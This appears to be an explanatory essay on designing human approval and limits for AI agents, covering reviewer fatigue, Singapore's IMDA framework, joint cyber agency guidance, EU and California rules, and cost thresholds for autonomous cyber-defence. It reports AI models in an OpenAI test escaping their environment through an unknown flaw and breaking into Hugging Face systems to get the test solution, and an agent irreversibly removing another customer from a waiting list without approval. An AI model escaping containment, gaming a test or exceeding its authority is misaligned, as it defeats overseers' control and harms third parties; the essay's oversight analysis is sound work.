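Even at 20 seconds each, approving all 300 actions takes longer than the agent's own work. To keep up with the agent, a reviewer would have 12 seconds per action, and the five important ones would be scattered among 295 that hardly matter. If she approves only those five, she can spend three minutes on each, which is enough to read the e-mail and compare the invoices with the orders. At that rate she could supervise four such agents. The agent could also do the reversible work first and present the five actions together, so that it interrupts her only once.

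Cutting the number of prompts is not enough. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The reviewer also needs something to check the action against, such as the orders, and a reason to care about the result.

Someone also has to identify the five actions correctly. The company could list the types that always need approval, such as payments, outgoing messages and deletions. A list is predictable, but it omits whatever the company did not think of. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Under a list of payments, messages and deletions, the removal might have counted as a routine change to a record.

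Asking the user for approval might not have protected the other customer either, because the user stood to gain from the change and could have approved it. Approval protects the user better than it protects anyone else, so the business that runs the waiting list needs its own limits on what other people's agents can change.

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. An agent that may pay up to 50 euros without approval could make 100 payments of 49 euros, so the company should also limit the daily total. The company can also make some actions reversible. If it keeps the old database for 30 days before permanently deleting it, the reviewer has only four actions left to approve.

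### What Singapore's framework asks for

Singapore's guidance on AI agents combines approvals, limits, automated monitoring and clear responsibility. The government launched it in January 2026 as recommendations for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's updated version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes "impractical at scale".

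Instead, IMDA wants organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It suggests high-stakes actions, irreversible ones, and unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own, such as purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Chinese technology company Tencent has its coding agent explain complicated commands in plain language, for example by telling the user that a command will copy a database without changing it.

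IMDA also recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. It prefers limits enforced by software to written instructions, which an agent may fail to follow. Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director decides which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This takes much less time than approving each salary, though a limit on the total doesn't by itself stop the agent from paying one employee too much and another too little.

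Dayos, a software company, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
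| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

The division is sensible, but Dayos is probably too optimistic in calling every action in the first group reversible. If the agent gives the wrong person access to salary data, Dayos can withdraw the access, but that person may already have read the salaries. An audit every two weeks might also find the mistake long after the damage is done.

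To keep approvals meaningful, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, or that the agent is rarely wrong. Planting errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, would show which is true.

Each agent should also have its own identity, which the organisation ties to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last two are weak choices, because employees in a department can blame one another and a supervising agent cannot be held accountable for harm. Organisations would do better to name one person with the authority to limit or withdraw the agent.

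### Other official guidance in 2026

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain similarly say that agents should not take high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. They say that the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. Their examples are resetting a system, deleting critical records, and sending data out of the organisation's network ("network egress").

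The last example is too broad. An agent sends data out every time it looks up technical documentation online, so a company that followed the advice literally would soon be back to hundreds of approval prompts. It would make more sense to require approval only when the data are confidential or the destination is unfamiliar.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A second agent adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if both are copies of one model.

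The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August, and recommended that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do. A cautious reader could take the recommendation to mean that a human should approve every action, an arrangement that worked badly for the testers.

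California's SB 1011, as introduced, came closer to requiring human approval of individual actions, but only for utilities' high-risk systems. The EU's AI Act does not require it for agents in general, and the European Commission describes its regulatory views on agents as preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. Approving single actions would not solve this, because each might look acceptable while the overall pattern changed.

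### Cyber defence

An agent that defends a computer network may have no time to wait for approval, because it has to keep up with the attacker. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an attack that several AI models carried out by themselves while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with their usual safeguards off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solution to the test.

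The agency thinks agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders too. It still wants people to approve higher-risk actions, and to be able to review, halt and, where necessary, reverse what agents do. This is difficult when a defensive action is both urgent and high-risk.

Suppose an alert suggests that an intruder is copying data from an online shop's payment server. An analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate, while an agent could disconnect the server within seconds. If the intruder is real, waiting costs 200,000 euros. If the alarm is false, disconnecting the server stops all sales until the analyst reconnects it, which costs 10,000 euros. The agent should act without approval only if

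chance of a real attack × harm from waiting > chance of a false alarm × harm from a wrong response

In this example, the agent should disconnect the payment server if the chance of a real attack is above about 5%. For an employee's laptop, where waiting during an attack might cost 20,000 euros and disconnecting it by mistake might cost 50, the threshold is about 0.25%. For a hospital system that shows nurses which drugs to give, disconnecting it by mistake might do as much harm as the attack, which would raise the threshold to 50%. If 2% of alerts are real, the agent should disconnect laptops by itself but ask a person before disconnecting the payment server or the hospital system.

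IMDA recommends denying an action when nobody is available to approve it. That is right for a payment that can wait until morning, but during an attack at 3 a.m., denying the action leaves the intruder connected. The operator should choose the default for each kind of response in advance, using the same comparison of harms, and keep someone on call. If both kinds of harm grow steadily with time, an analyst who takes five minutes instead of 20 reduces each by three-quarters.

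An attacker who knows what triggers the agent's automatic responses could also set off false alarms to make it shut down the business. A cap on those responses would limit the damage, much as trading rules make an algorithm stop after a set number of repetitions. For example, the agent might disconnect up to 20 laptops an hour and then need a person's permission to continue. The cap would also slow the response to a real attack that spread faster than that, so the operator has to weigh both dangers when setting it.

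The operator can reduce the conflict further by separating containment from repair. Disconnecting a laptop is urgent and easy to reverse, while wiping it may destroy files and evidence and can usually wait. The agent could disconnect the laptop immediately and let a person decide whether to wipe it and when to reconnect it.
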